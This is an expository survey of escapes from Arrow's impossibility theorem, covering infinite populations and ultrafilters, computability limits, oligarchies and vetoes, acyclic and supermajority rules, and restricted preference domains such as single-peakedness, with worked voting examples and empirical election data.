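Kumabe and Mihara (2007), in *Computability of simple games*, suggest two uses for a model with infinitely many people. It can include all future generations, assuming there is no last one. It can also represent a finite group planning for infinitely many possible states of the world, with each person counted once in each state.

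Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann worked out in 1972 how rules for such populations distribute power. If a rule meets Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship, its decisive groups form an ultrafilter. This is a collection of groups with four properties:

- It includes the whole population but not the empty group.
- If it includes a group, it includes every larger group that contains that group.
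- If it includes two groups, it includes the group of people who belong to both.
- For any group, it includes either that group or the group of everyone else.

The first two properties follow from weak Pareto and the definition of a decisive group, and the last follows from splitting the whole population in two. The third concerns two decisive groups, G and H. If we split G into the people who are also in H and the people who aren't, one part must be decisive. It must be the part inside H, because if the part outside H were decisive, its members could all prefer x to y while everyone in H preferred y to x, and society would have to prefer each to the other.

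All the groups that contain Ann form what mathematicians call a principal ultrafilter. If these are a rule's decisive groups, Ann is the dictator. An ultrafilter is principal exactly when it includes a finite group (Konieczny 2013, *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory*). In a finite population every group is finite, so every ultrafilter is principal, and every rule whose decisive groups form an ultrafilter has a dictator. An infinite population also has non-principal ultrafilters, which include only infinite groups.

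A non-principal ultrafilter gives a rule without a dictator. The rule groups people by their rankings. Three options allow 13 rankings, so there are at most 13 groups, and exactly one of them belongs to the ultrafilter. Society adopts that group's ranking. The rule also satisfies independence, because its comparison of x and y depends only on which of three groups belongs to the ultrafilter: those who prefer x, those who prefer y, or those who are indifferent.

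Such a rule still concentrates power. If we number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered people are decisive, so half the population can overrule the other half on everything. If we sort people by the last three digits of their numbers, exactly one of the 1,000 groups is decisive, and it can overrule the other 999. Sorting by the last six digits gives a decisive group that contains one person in a million.

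Kirman and Sondermann said that these rules have an "invisible dictator". Menon (2016), in *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters*, explains the idea for a population numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mathematicians can enlarge the population by adding a limit point for each non-principal ultrafilter, much as they fill the gaps between fractions with irrational numbers. In every profile, the limit point takes the ranking held by a group in its ultrafilter, and society adopts that ranking. The limit point is therefore a dictator in the enlarged population, though it isn't one of the original people. In Bonifacio's terms, every profile is still dictatorial, because society always copies somebody's ranking and no one else can change it alone, but the person copied isn't the same in every profile.

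### Rules that nobody can carry out

The bigger practical problem is that nobody can state the rule. Someone would have to decide whether the odd or the even numbers prevail, then settle infinitely many more questions of this kind without contradicting an earlier answer. Konieczny writes that principal ultrafilters are the only ones anyone can describe explicitly. To prove that others exist, mathematicians usually rely on the axiom of choice, which lets them make infinitely many choices at once without giving a method. The standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove this without some principle of this kind. Eastaugh points out that Fishburn's result, applied to infinite populations of every size, is equivalent to the claim that every infinite set has a non-principal ultrafilter.

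A rule that no computer can follow also raises a problem of fairness. Kumabe and Mihara argue that an algorithm gives the same result whoever carries it out and leaves no room for personal judgment, which is part of what people mean by due process.

In the 1990s, Mihara studied an infinite population in which the only groups that counted were those whose membership a computer program could determine. Even then, anyone with a non-dictatorial rule that met Arrow's other conditions could use it to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so no program can carry out such a rule.

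Kumabe and Mihara similarly found that when infinitely many people vote yes or no, no voting rule that a program can carry out treats everyone alike. To carry out a rule, the program must always be able to reach the result after checking finitely many people, although which people it has to check may depend on how they vote.

Eastaugh worked out how much mathematics the escape requires when the people, the groups and the profiles can all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In this setting, Fishburn's result needs assumptions of the same strength as the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result in a first course on analysis, and doesn't need the axiom of choice. Arrow's theorem needs much less and can be proved in a system that roughly corresponds to computable mathematics. So the objection that the escape depends on exotic axioms fails for these populations, but the objection about computers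 still applies. Eastaugh constructed a population of this kind that a program can describe completely, but any non-dictatorial rule for it would again solve the halting problem.

### Large but finite populations

Under pairwise majority, cycles don't become rare as a finite population grows, at least when rankings are random. Suppose each person is equally likely to have any of the six strict rankings of three options. With three people, 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle, or about 5.6 per cent. As the number of people grows, the chance approaches 8.8 per cent, a figure Mossel traces to Guilbaud in 1952.

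We can derive this figure by giving the three majority results, a, b and c, the value +1 if they point forward and −1 if they point backward. The expression (1 + ab + bc + ca)/4 equals 1 when all three results point the same way, which is a cycle, and 0 otherwise, so its average is the chance of a cycle. Of the six rankings, two point the same way on A against B as on B against C, and four point opposite ways, so the correlation between a person's votes on the two pairs is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. With many people, the vote margins approach a normal distribution with the same correlation, and the average of ab approaches 1 − 2 arccos(−1/3)/π, or about −0.216. By symmetry, bc and ca have the same average. The chance of a cycle is therefore about (1 − 3 × 0.216)/4, or 0.088.

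Real voters don't pick their rankings at random, and cycles are probably less likely when one option is clearly more popular than the others. But if rankings are random and the population is large, majority rule has the lowest chance of a cycle among rules that meet independence, treat all the options alike, reverse the result between two options when everyone reverses their vote, and give each person only a tiny influence. This follows from the Majority Is Stablest theorem, which Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved.

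Other rules can produce fewer cycles by giving some people more influence. In 2002 Gil Kalai showed that a rule for three options that meets independence and treats the options alike must be close to a dictatorship if it produces very few cycles. If such a rule produces a cycle in a small share of profiles, its outcome differs from some dictatorship's in at most a fixed multiple of that share.

Mossel's minimum chance of a cycle, which holds for any number of people, also covers rules that don't treat the options alike, but it is much lower. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) puts it at about exp(−C/ε²¹), where C is a constant and ε is the share of profiles in which the rule differs from the nearest cycle-free rule that meets independence. For ε = 0.1, this is exp(−10²¹C), which is almost zero. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) raised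 the minimum for three options to Cε³, with a different constant, and showed that little further improvement is possible. Keller describes this constant as extremely low, so a designer can't use the formula to predict how often a rule will fail.

Requiring a ranking every time but allowing a few violations of independence doesn't help much either. According to *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009), a rule that always gives a ranking and meets independence in a large share of profiles must agree with a dictatorship in a large share of them. The Borda count disagrees with every dictatorship in many profiles, so its violations of independence can't be confined to a few unusual ones.

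## Settling for less than a full social ranking

A committee filling a single post needs only a best candidate. A panel that funds projects until its money runs out needs a full ranking, because it doesn't know where it will have to stop. Arrow's social ordering condition requires every rule to produce a full ranking. A group that needs less might hope to find a rule that meets the other four conditions.

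### What a ranking is for

Arrow replied to Buchanan that a transitive social preference keeps the final choice from depending on the path taken to it. He did not develop the idea, but Charles Plott did in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Plott imagined a group that divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners. The procedure is path independent if the first division never affects the final result. Pairwise majority fails this test with the 100 people. If they begin with the pairs {A, B} and {B, C}, A and B advance and A wins. If they begin with {A, C} and {B, C}, C and B advance and B wins. If they begin with {A, B} and {A, C}, A and C advance and C wins.

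In a 1976 paper reprinted in Suzumura (2007), *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura gave two reasons to care about path independence. A group with many options has to work in stages, since comparing everything at once takes too much effort, and path independence stops anyone from gaining by arranging the stages. It also rules out arbitrary features such as a bias towards the status quo.

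A quasi-transitive social preference is enough for path independence, even if it is not a full ranking. Quasi-transitivity means that if society strictly prefers x to y and y to z, it strictly prefers x to z, but if x ties with y and y ties with z, x need not tie with z. If A knocks out B at an early stage, A also beats anything that B would have beaten later, so B's absence from the final makes no difference.

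### Ties that don't carry over

Amartya Sen found a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions and gives quasi-transitive results. Under this rule, society prefers x to y if at least one person does and nobody prefers y to x. If society prefers neither option to the other, the two tie.

The 100 people disagree about every pair of options, so A, B and C all tie. If the 35 who rank B over C over A did not vote, the other 65 would agree that A is better than B but disagree about how C compares with either. C would then tie with both A and B even though A is above B, which quasi-transitivity allows but a full ranking does not.

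The group still has to act when options tie, and breaking ties pair by pair can bring the cycle back. Suppose the 40 who rank A first stay away instead, and the group settles every tie alphabetically. The remaining 60 all prefer C to A but disagree about the other two pairs, so alphabetical order puts A over B and B over C, which completes a cycle. The group could avoid this by using alphabetical order only once, to pick among the options that nothing beats. In a divided group, though, alphabetical order would decide nearly everything.

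Sen didn't expect people to find the rule attractive. The philosopher Frederic Schick had also proposed giving up transitive ties as a way out of Arrow's dilemma. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969, Gibbard (2014) showed that every rule that meets the remaining conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy", named after the right of a single deputy to block the old Polish parliament. Under such a rule, a particular set of people get their way whenever they all agree, and society is indifferent whenever they are divided. Sen's rule is an oligarchy that includes everybody, and a dictatorship is one with a single member.

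The proof of Arrow's theorem splits decisive groups into smaller ones until one person is left. If ties in the social ranking need not be transitive, the splitting can stop at a group of several people. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a short proof that each member of that group has a veto.

Let G be a smallest decisive group, and suppose that Ann, a member of G, prefers x to y. If everyone else in G agrees with her, society prefers x to y. Otherwise, introduce a third option, w. The members of G who prefer x to y rank w between the two, the other members of G rank w last, and everyone outside G ranks w first. Nobody changes how they rank x against y.

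1. Society prefers x to w, because everyone in G does.
2. If society also preferred y to x, it would have to prefer y to w (quasi-transitivity).
3. The only people who prefer y to w are the members of G who don't share Ann's preference for x over y. They would have prevailed against everyone else, which would make them a decisive group smaller than G. There is no such group.

So society doesn't prefer y to x, and Ann has a veto.

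The larger the oligarchy, the less often the rule ranks one option above another. If each member is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, three members agree one time in four and ten members one time in 512. People outside the oligarchy can influence a comparison only when some member is indifferent. A rule that treats everyone alike must include everyone in the oligarchy. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard called such a system "vastly unsatisfactory".

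*General possibility theorems for group decisions* (Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein, 1972) contains the first published proof of Gibbard's theorem. It also shows that, with three or more people, no oligarchy of two or more can satisfy positive responsiveness, the condition in May's argument for majority rule that one person's change of mind breaks a tie. When two oligarchs disagree, the options tie whatever a third person thinks.

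One justification for intransitive ties is that some differences are too small to matter. Semiorders capture this idea by treating options as tied when the difference between them falls below a fixed threshold. Blair and Pollak, in *Collective rationality and dictatorship*, showed that requiring social preferences to be semiorders leads back to a dictator. Four options are enough to show why. Semiorders are quasi-transitive, so the rule must be an oligarchy. Suppose it has at least two members, who all prefer x to y and y to z, but one puts w first and another puts w last. Society then ranks x above y and y above z, but ties w with all three. This is impossible in a semiorder, because x is more than two thresholds above z and w cannot be within one threshold of both. The oligarchy can therefore have only one member.

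### Only ruling out cycles

A group that only needs to choose an option can weaken the requirement further, to acyclicity. A social preference is acyclic if its strict part has no cycles. This condition is necessary and sufficient for every finite menu to contain an unbeaten option. A search for one can start at any option and keep moving to an option that beats the current one. Without cycles, the search never returns to an earlier option, so it must stop at an unbeaten one.

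A supermajority rule meets this demand if the threshold is high enough. With m options, society prefers x to y when more than (m − 1)/m of the people who aren't indifferent between them prefer x. For 100 people with no ties in their rankings, the thresholds are:

| Options | Votes needed to rank x above y | Votes that can block this |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 50 |
| 3 | 67 | 34 |
| 4 | 76 | 25 |
| 5 | 81 | 20 |
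| 10 | 91 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

Suppose 100 people rank ten options, and society prefers one option to another only if fewer than ten people disagree. These social preferences can't form a cycle. A cycle would have at most ten links, so fewer than 100 people could disagree with even one link. At least one person would then agree with every link, and that person's own ranking would contain the cycle, which is impossible.

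The threshold can't be lower. Suppose a club of 100 has four possible rulebooks and switches whenever at least two-thirds of its members want to. Four groups of 25 rank the rulebooks in the same circular order, each starting from a different one. The club can then vote by 75 to 25 to move from the first rulebook to the second, the second to the third, the third to the fourth, and the fourth back to the first. A two-thirds threshold therefore prevents cycles only when there are no more than three options.

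In the original example, an option needs 67 votes to beat another under this rule, so the only win is B over C, with 75 votes. A ties with both B and C, although 65 people prefer A to B and 60 prefer C to A. The rule eliminates C and leaves A and B unbeaten.

Acyclicity doesn't guarantee path independence. If five of the 35 people changed their ranking to C over A over B, there would be 70 votes for A over B, 70 for B over C and 60 for C over A. Society would prefer A to B and B to C, with A and C tied. Choosing from all three options at once gives A, since A beats B and B beats C. But if the group first eliminates B in a vote against A, the final between A and C is a tie, because only B beats C.

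With three options, none of the 100 people has a personal veto, so acyclic rules can spread power more evenly than Gibbard's oligarchies while still ranking some options above others. But the supermajority rule lacks positive responsiveness. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein proved that, with four or more people, any acyclic rule that has positive responsiveness and meets weak Pareto and independence must give someone a veto over every pair of options.

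Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, dropped positive responsiveness and required only that the rule treat options alike and that extra support never hurt an option. Under those assumptions and independence, if we divide the people into no more groups than there are options, at least one group has a veto. Suppose no group has one. Then for each group, everyone else together can overrule it on any pair. Now suppose the groups rank the options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option, as in the club. At most one group disagrees with ranking any option above the next one in the circle, so society ranks each option above the next, which produces a cycle.

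If there are at least as many options as people, each group can be a single person, so some individual has a veto. A rule that also treats people alike must give everyone a veto. For example, such a rule would give a veto to every member of a committee of seven choosing among seven applicants.

Giving some options special treatment doesn't help much. Blair and Pollak (1982) showed in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* that when there are more options than people, someone can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100 per cent.

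Many rules work from a list of winning groups, each of which can put one option above another. A theorem that Nakamura proved in 1979 gives the exact limit on how many options such a rule can handle while always leaving one unbeaten. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2010) extended the theorem. That limit is one less than the number of groups in the smallest collection of winning groups with no member in common. Under majority rule, the majorities of 65, 75 and 60 have no member in common, so the limit is two options. If one person belongs to every winning group, no such collection exists and the rule can handle any finite number of options.

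Donald Brown described rules under which society can prefer x to y only if a core group of veto holders all agree and some other people agree too. The United Nations Security Council works roughly this way. A substantive resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The other ten members have some power because the five can't pass a resolution alone.

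### Leaving options unranked

Sen's rule ranks A and B as equally good whenever people disagree about them, which is strange when 65 people prefer A and 35 prefer B. Another approach keeps social preference fully transitive but allows it to be incomplete, so the rule can leave a pair unranked.

Weymark proved that this produces an oligarchy too. The proof is nearly the same as before, but if two oligarchs disagree about x and y, the pair is now unranked instead of tied. If the rule also treats people alike, and society prefers x to y whenever someone does and nobody prefers y, then society must hold x to be at least as good as y exactly when everyone does.

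Gaps describe disagreement more accurately than ties, but they don't help a group choose. Weymark points out that when nobody is indifferent between options, the same oligarchy leaves the same options unbeaten under either approach. In the group of 100, all three options remain unbeaten. A dictator would give a nearly complete ranking, and each extra oligarch can add gaps but never remove them.

Allowing gaps in the social ranking doesn't guarantee an escape from dictatorship. Holliday and Kelley show that there is still a dictator if strict social preference is negatively transitive, meaning that if society prefers neither x to y nor y to z, it doesn't prefer x to z. This is because filling every gap with a tie would then give a full ranking with the same strict preferences, and Arrow's theorem would apply.

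### Choosing without a social preference

A rule can also do without a social preference altogether and simply name one or more acceptable options from each menu. Such a list of choices is a choice function. Two conditions connect what it picks from different menus:

- Contraction consistency: an option chosen from a menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Expansion consistency: an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when they are combined.

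According to Suzumura and his co-authors, Arrow's story of the dead candidate supports the first of these two conditions, although Arrow told it in support of independence. Kretz and Puppe (2025) explain in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* that if both conditions hold, the choices are the unbeaten options of some acyclic social preference. A rule that really does without a social preference must therefore violate at least one of the conditions.

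Path independence implies contraction consistency but not expansion consistency. Suppose a committee of two accepts each member's favourite from any menu. One member ranks A over B over C, and the other ranks C over B over A. The committee accepts B against A alone and against C alone, since one member prefers B in each case. From all three options, it accepts only A and C. No social preference could produce these choices. The committee is still path independent, because a member's favourite overall is also that member's favourite at every stage.

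Plott had suggested that giving up the social preference would avoid Arrow's immediate result. Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura showed in 1976 that this gains little. With three or more people, a path-independent rule that meets weak Pareto and independence gives someone a veto over every pair. The main step is to show that choices from pairs are quasi-transitive. Suppose the rule picks only A from A and B, and only B from B and C. If the group faces all three options and starts with B and C, B goes through and A wins. If it starts with A and B, A goes through to meet C. Path independence requires the two results to match, so the rule picks only A from A and C. The veto argument then works as before.

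The same paper examines contraction consistency on its own. With four or more people, combining it with positive responsiveness again gives someone a veto over every pair of alternatives. The paper concludes that requiring a social preference was not the cause of the impossibility.

Kretz and Puppe let people submit choice functions too, and require that whether the group accepts x from a menu depend only on who would accept x from that menu. If everyone's choices, and the group's, must satisfy both contraction and expansion consistency, the only rules that never penalise an option for gaining support are dictatorships. Requiring path independence instead allows oligarchies, which accept whatever any oligarch would. Expansion consistency is the main obstacle, because with four or more options, requiring it alone forces a dictator on every menu except the full set. Without it, quotas become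 possible. For example, the 100 people could accept an option from any menu if at least 34 of them would choose it. When there are at most three options, one always reaches that number. From A, B and C they would accept A, with 40 first places, and B, with 35.

### Where a veto is tolerable

Three business partners may accept giving each other a veto. They can talk until they agree, none can carry out the plan without the others, and perhaps none would have joined without a veto. Holliday and Kelley likewise accept unanimity for some small committees that value it and can reach it.

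The rules in this section describe a blocked comparison as a tie or a gap, but in practice, when a committee fails to agree, the existing arrangement usually continues. A veto then protects anyone who likes that arrangement and does nothing for anyone it harms. Partners who can dissolve their firm can escape a harmful arrangement, but the residents of a polluted town may have no way out.

If each person in a large population has a veto, almost nothing passes. A supermajority rule avoids this only when there are few options, and even with three options, the 100 people settled only that B is better than C. Holliday and Kelley conclude that a practical voting rule for many people and many options has to weaken independence, and they also weaken the demand for a ranking.

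## Limiting the preferences the rule must handle

Pairwise majority fails only one of Arrow's conditions, and it fails that one because some profiles produce a cycle. A group that knows those profiles can't arise can use pairwise majority and always get a full ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-member committee where, in every profile, at least two members have the same strict ranking. The majority ranking is then the one they share, and nobody is a dictator as long as each member sometimes disagrees with the other two.

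Few groups agree that much, so the more useful patterns allow disagreement about which option is best, as long as people see the options in a similar way.

### Options along a line

The economist Duncan Black described the best-known pattern in 1948. It fits choices of a quantity, such as a thermostat setting or a tax rate. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) points out that it would be odd for a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent to rank 70 per cent second and 40 per cent third.

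A ranking is single-peaked on a line of options if the options get steadily worse as we move away from the person's favourite in either direction. Equivalently, of any three options, the one between the other two is never the worst. A profile is single-peaked if everybody's ranking is single-peaked on the same line.

No line fits the original 100 people. C is last for 40 of them, A for 35 and B for 25, so whichever option we put in the middle, somebody ranks it last. But suppose the 25 people who rank C over A over B change to C over B over A. Now B is never last, and the line A, B, C fits everyone. B beats A by 60 votes to 40 and C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40, so the majority ranking is B over C over A. (Plurality still puts A first, with 40 votes, although A loses both of its head-to-head contests.)

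Any single-peaked profile with an odd number of people and no ties in their rankings gives a majority ranking. To prove this, we order the people from left to right by their favourite options and let M be the middle person's favourite.

1. Take any option to the left of M. The middle person and everyone further right prefer M to it, and they are a majority.
2. Take any option to the right of M. The middle person and everyone further left prefer M to it, and they are a majority too. So M beats every other option.
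3. Delete M from everyone's ranking. The rankings are still single-peaked on the shortened line, so the favourite of the new middle person beats everything that remains. Repeating this produces the whole ranking.

The middle person can change from one round to the next, so the final ranking may not match anyone's own. For example, if three people rank four options as ABCD, BCDA and CBAD, the majority ranking is BCAD.

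### Even numbers and phantom voters

The even number of people caused no problem in the changed example because the 50th and 51st people in the line both favour B. When the two middle people disagree, ties can prevent majority voting from producing a consistent ranking. Suppose 50 people rank A over B over C and the other 50 rank B over C over A. A ties with both B and C, yet everyone prefers B to C. Strict majority preferences still never form a cycle, so there is always an unbeaten option, but Arrow required a full ranking.

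Adding a phantom voter fixes this. The phantom is an invented ballot that fits the line and stays the same whatever the real voters want. The total is then odd, so Black's result applies. Independence holds because the phantom's ranking never changes, and weak Pareto holds because one phantom can't outvote everybody else. If the phantom ranks B over A over C, the 100 people get that ranking. A different phantom could have put A first, so the rule's designer chooses in advance which side wins a tie.

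In 1980 Hervé Moulin described a family of rules for picking one option on a known line. With n people, the designer fixes n − 1 phantom favourites, and the rule picks the median of the real and phantom favourites together. If three housemates want 18, 20 and 25 degrees and both phantoms are at 15, the median is 18, so the lowest request wins. Phantoms spread evenly along the line give something close to the average request. Moulin's rules are the only ones that treat people alike, never pick an option when everyone prefers another, and give nobody a reason to misreport. Someone who wants a lower temperature than the median can't pull the median down by asking for a still lower one, and asking for a higher one can only push it up.

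### People along a line

We can also order the people instead of the options. A profile is single-crossing if we can line people up so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one stands to the left of everyone who prefers the other. Economists expect this for preferences over income tax rates when people are ordered by income. If someone prefers a higher rate to a lower one, everyone poorer probably does too.

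With an odd number of people, the median person's whole ranking is the majority ranking. Suppose the median person prefers x to y, where x and y are any two options. Preferences between x and y switch at most once along the line, so either everyone to the left or everyone to the right also prefers x to y. Those people and the median person together form a majority.

The changed group of 100 is single-crossing when the 40, the 35 and the 25 are lined up in that order. The 50th and 51st people both rank B over C over A, and so does the majority. A group can be single-crossing without being single-peaked. For example, three people who rank A over B over C, C over A over B, and C over B over A are single-crossing in that order, but each option is last for one of them, so they are not single-peaked on any ordering of the options.

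If something outside the ballots, such as income, fixes the order of the people, the same person is in the middle of every profile the rule has to handle, and that person's ranking always becomes society's. By Arrow's definition that person is a dictator, even though the group decides by majority vote. To avoid a dictator, the domain must include profiles with different people in the middle.

### The exact limit

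Amartya Sen found a much weaker pattern in 1966. A profile is value-restricted if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks best of the three, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks worst. Single-peaked profiles qualify because, of any three options on the line, nobody ranks the one between the other two worst. The profiles that Arrow described, in which each set of three options may have its own line, also qualify. Markström, Riis and Zhou (2024), in *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality*, study Arrow's profiles and note that they allow no more distinct rankings than one shared line does.

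The original 100 people break Sen's condition as thoroughly as possible:

| Option | People who rank it first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 35 | 40 |

Any majority cycle violates value restriction, the condition that among any three options, at least one is never ranked first, never ranked second or never ranked last. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any two of those majorities share at least one voter. So at least one voter ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Together, these three voters rank each option first, second and last.

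The condition is also necessary in one sense. If people may hold any ranking from a fixed list that contains those three rankings, then some profile has a cycle. For example, if 50 people rank A over B over C, 50 rank B over C over A, and one ranks C over A over B, then A beats B by 51 votes to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50.

Majority rule can still produce a ranking when a profile violates the condition. If 60 of 100 people rank C over A over B, that is also the majority ranking, whatever the other 40 prefer.

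In 1969, Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik settled the general case, which allows ties in people's rankings and any number of people. Majorities are certain to give a full ranking exactly when every three permitted options meet a condition called extremal restriction: if anyone strictly ranks x over y over z, then everyone who prefers z to x ranks z over y over x. The two groups of 50 fail this condition because those who prefer C to A rank B over C over A, not C over B over A. If the group needs only an unbeaten option, three options that fail extremal restriction are still acceptable if they are value-restricted (ignoring people indifferent between all three) or include a pair x and y such that everyone considers x at least as good as y.

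### How much freedom is left

Five options have 120 strict rankings, and only 16 of them are single-peaked on a given line. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The other patterns are about as tight:

| Options | All strict rankings | Most in a single-crossing profile | Single-peaked on one line | Most in any cycle-free list |
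|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 29 | 128 | 224 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 46 | 512 | at least 1,104 |

The last column gives the length of the longest list of rankings from which an odd number of people can choose freely without ever producing a cycle. In 1978 R. C. Johnson conjectured that no such list could be longer than the single-peaked one. A counterexample appeared in 1984, but John Craven, unaware of it, made the same conjecture in 1992, and Peter Fishburn disproved it with a list of 20 rankings of five options.

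Mathematicians know the exact maximum only for up to eight options. In *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026) used a supercomputer to find larger lists than any known before for every number of options from nine to 20. They built each list by joining two overlapping lists for one option fewer. They then used these lists in an earlier method, which combines lists for smaller numbers of options, to set records for 21 to 25 options. Their list for 20 options has 3,155,366 rankings, about one in 770 billion of all possible rankings. It also limits voters' first choices to at most six of the 20 options.

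A longer list of allowed rankings doesn't necessarily give people more freedom. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) measures freedom by the average number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn a random ranking into the nearest one on the list, where fewer swaps mean more freedom. By this measure, the record list of 224 rankings for eight options does worse than some lists with only 128. For six options, the paper compares all 256,895 cycle-free lists that can't be extended. In the best one, people go through the options in a shared order and put each at either the top or the bottom of the places still open. This list might suit divisive proposals, each of which people either love or hate.

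A group that needs only a winner, not a full ranking, can allow a much wider range of preferences. Suppose everyone ranks one compromise option first or second and orders the rest freely. With an odd number of people, either some other option has more than half of the first places and wins, or the compromise beats every rival. Cycles can still occur among the options below the winner. Almost any ranking can be made to fit this pattern by moving one option, and Faliszewski and colleagues found that patterns of this general kind can come as close as one likes to full freedom as the number of options grows.

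### Looking for structure in real preferences

We can test whether a profile is single-peaked without knowing the line in advance. Any option that somebody ranks last must go at an end of the line, so if there are three or more such options, no line fits. Otherwise, we put them at the ends, delete them from the rankings and repeat with the remaining options, checking at each step which end a new option must go next to. Two people are enough to cause a conflict. If one ranks A, D, B, C and the other C, D, B, A, then A and C must be the ends, but the first ranking requires B next to C and the second requires it next to A. The time this test takes grows only in proportion to the size of the data. A computer can test for value restriction by checking every set of three options.

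A single eccentric ballot is enough to make a profile violate the restriction, so researchers also measure how far the profile is from satisfying it. They count the fewest voters or options they would have to delete, or the fewest swaps of neighbouring options they would have to make in the rankings. If deleting a few voters is enough, those voters may have misunderstood the question. If deleting one option is enough, voters may be judging that option on other grounds, as when they reject a tax rate because it is the current one. Researchers can quickly find the fewest options to delete, but no known method quickly finds the fewest voters to delete in every large case.

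A profile that is close to single-peaked can still produce a cycle. In the group of 101, deleting one person leaves a single-peaked profile, but adding that person back creates a cycle. The size of the majorities matters, because if deleting k people leaves a majority ranking in which every winning margin is more than k votes, adding them back can't reverse any result.

Real data rarely fit these restrictions. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, drew 500 elections from each of 12 datasets, with 15 options and 30 votes per election. Only 1.3 per cent were single-peaked and 2.3 per cent single-crossing. Of the 79 single-peaked elections, 77 came from weekly rankings of fighters, which barely change from one week to the next. Deleting 23 of the 30 votes was enough to make only about half of the elections fit. However, the votes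 were mostly sports results, music charts and statistical indicators, and there is no reason to expect data such as lap times to follow a political spectrum.

Ballots cast by people have not fitted a single line any better. Boehmer and Schaar cite a study of two sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 voters, in which over 95 per cent of the voters would have to be removed for the rest to fit one line. Another study, of film ratings from Netflix, found that 0.03 per cent of elections with three or four films were single-peaked. Yet Boehmer and Schaar also found that value-restricted elections were quite common and that most elections had an option that beat all the others. Majorities usually avoid cycles even when voters' preferences don't fit one line, so the data support pairwise majority as a practical method much better than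 they support a guarantee that cycles won't occur.

Discussion may bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked along a shared line. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using Deliberative Polls, which survey a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue in depth. Preferences were closer to single-peaked afterwards, and not merely because people had come to agree on the best option. The change was greater among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively and on less prominent issues. Discussion is therefore less promising for prominent controversies, where people arrive with settled views.

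### More than one dimension

Options often differ in several respects, as candidates do on taxes and immigration, or an AI system's answers do in accuracy and tone. Adding a second line to represent this removes most of the protection against cycles. Suppose we require only that a person prefer y to z when y lies between z and the person's favourite on both lines. Elkind and colleagues show that every profile with up to four options fits some pair of lines, and every profile with up to 16 options fits some set of three. The original 100 people fit two lines and still produce a cycle.

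Majority voting easily produces cycles when people divide money. Suppose three people split $100 by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible. They start with $50, $50 and $0. The first and third people prefer $60, $0 and $40. The second and third then prefer $0, $45 and $55, after which the first and second prefer to go back to $50, $50 and $0.

Suppose policies are points in a space of two or more dimensions, and people prefer points closer to their own ideal. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, unless some point is a median in every direction, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that everybody likes less than the starting point. A point is a median in every direction if any straight line through it (or plane, in three dimensions) leaves no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If three people's ideals form a triangle, no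 such point exists, and in larger groups that have one, a small change in one person's ideal can eliminate it.

McKelvey's result assumes that someone can keep proposing new policies and that people vote for what they prefer each time. A legislature can prevent majority votes from moving endlessly between policies by voting on one dimension at a time. If people's views on each dimension don't depend on the others, the median position wins each vote. But the combined policy may still lose to some other package, and whoever defines the dimensions has some control over which policy results.

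### Ballots that break the pattern

A public election can't throw out ballots that break the pattern, but its designer could offer only ballots that fit it, for instance by asking each person only for a favourite tax rate. As *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) points out, this forces people with other preferences to misreport them. Someone who thinks a half-funded public service is worse than either a well-funded one or none at all has no way to say so. The resulting ranking has no cycles because the ballot left out the preferences that might have caused one.

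A rule can also accept every ballot, use pairwise majority when it gives a ranking, and switch to another method when it doesn't. Black suggested electing the option that beats all the others and using the Borda count if there is none. A rule that ranks the options this way has an unrestricted domain, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. With the Borda count as the fallback, it violates independence in the same case as the Borda count alone. If the 35 people who rank B over C over A swap C and A, A overtakes B.

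## What independence demands and how it can be relaxed

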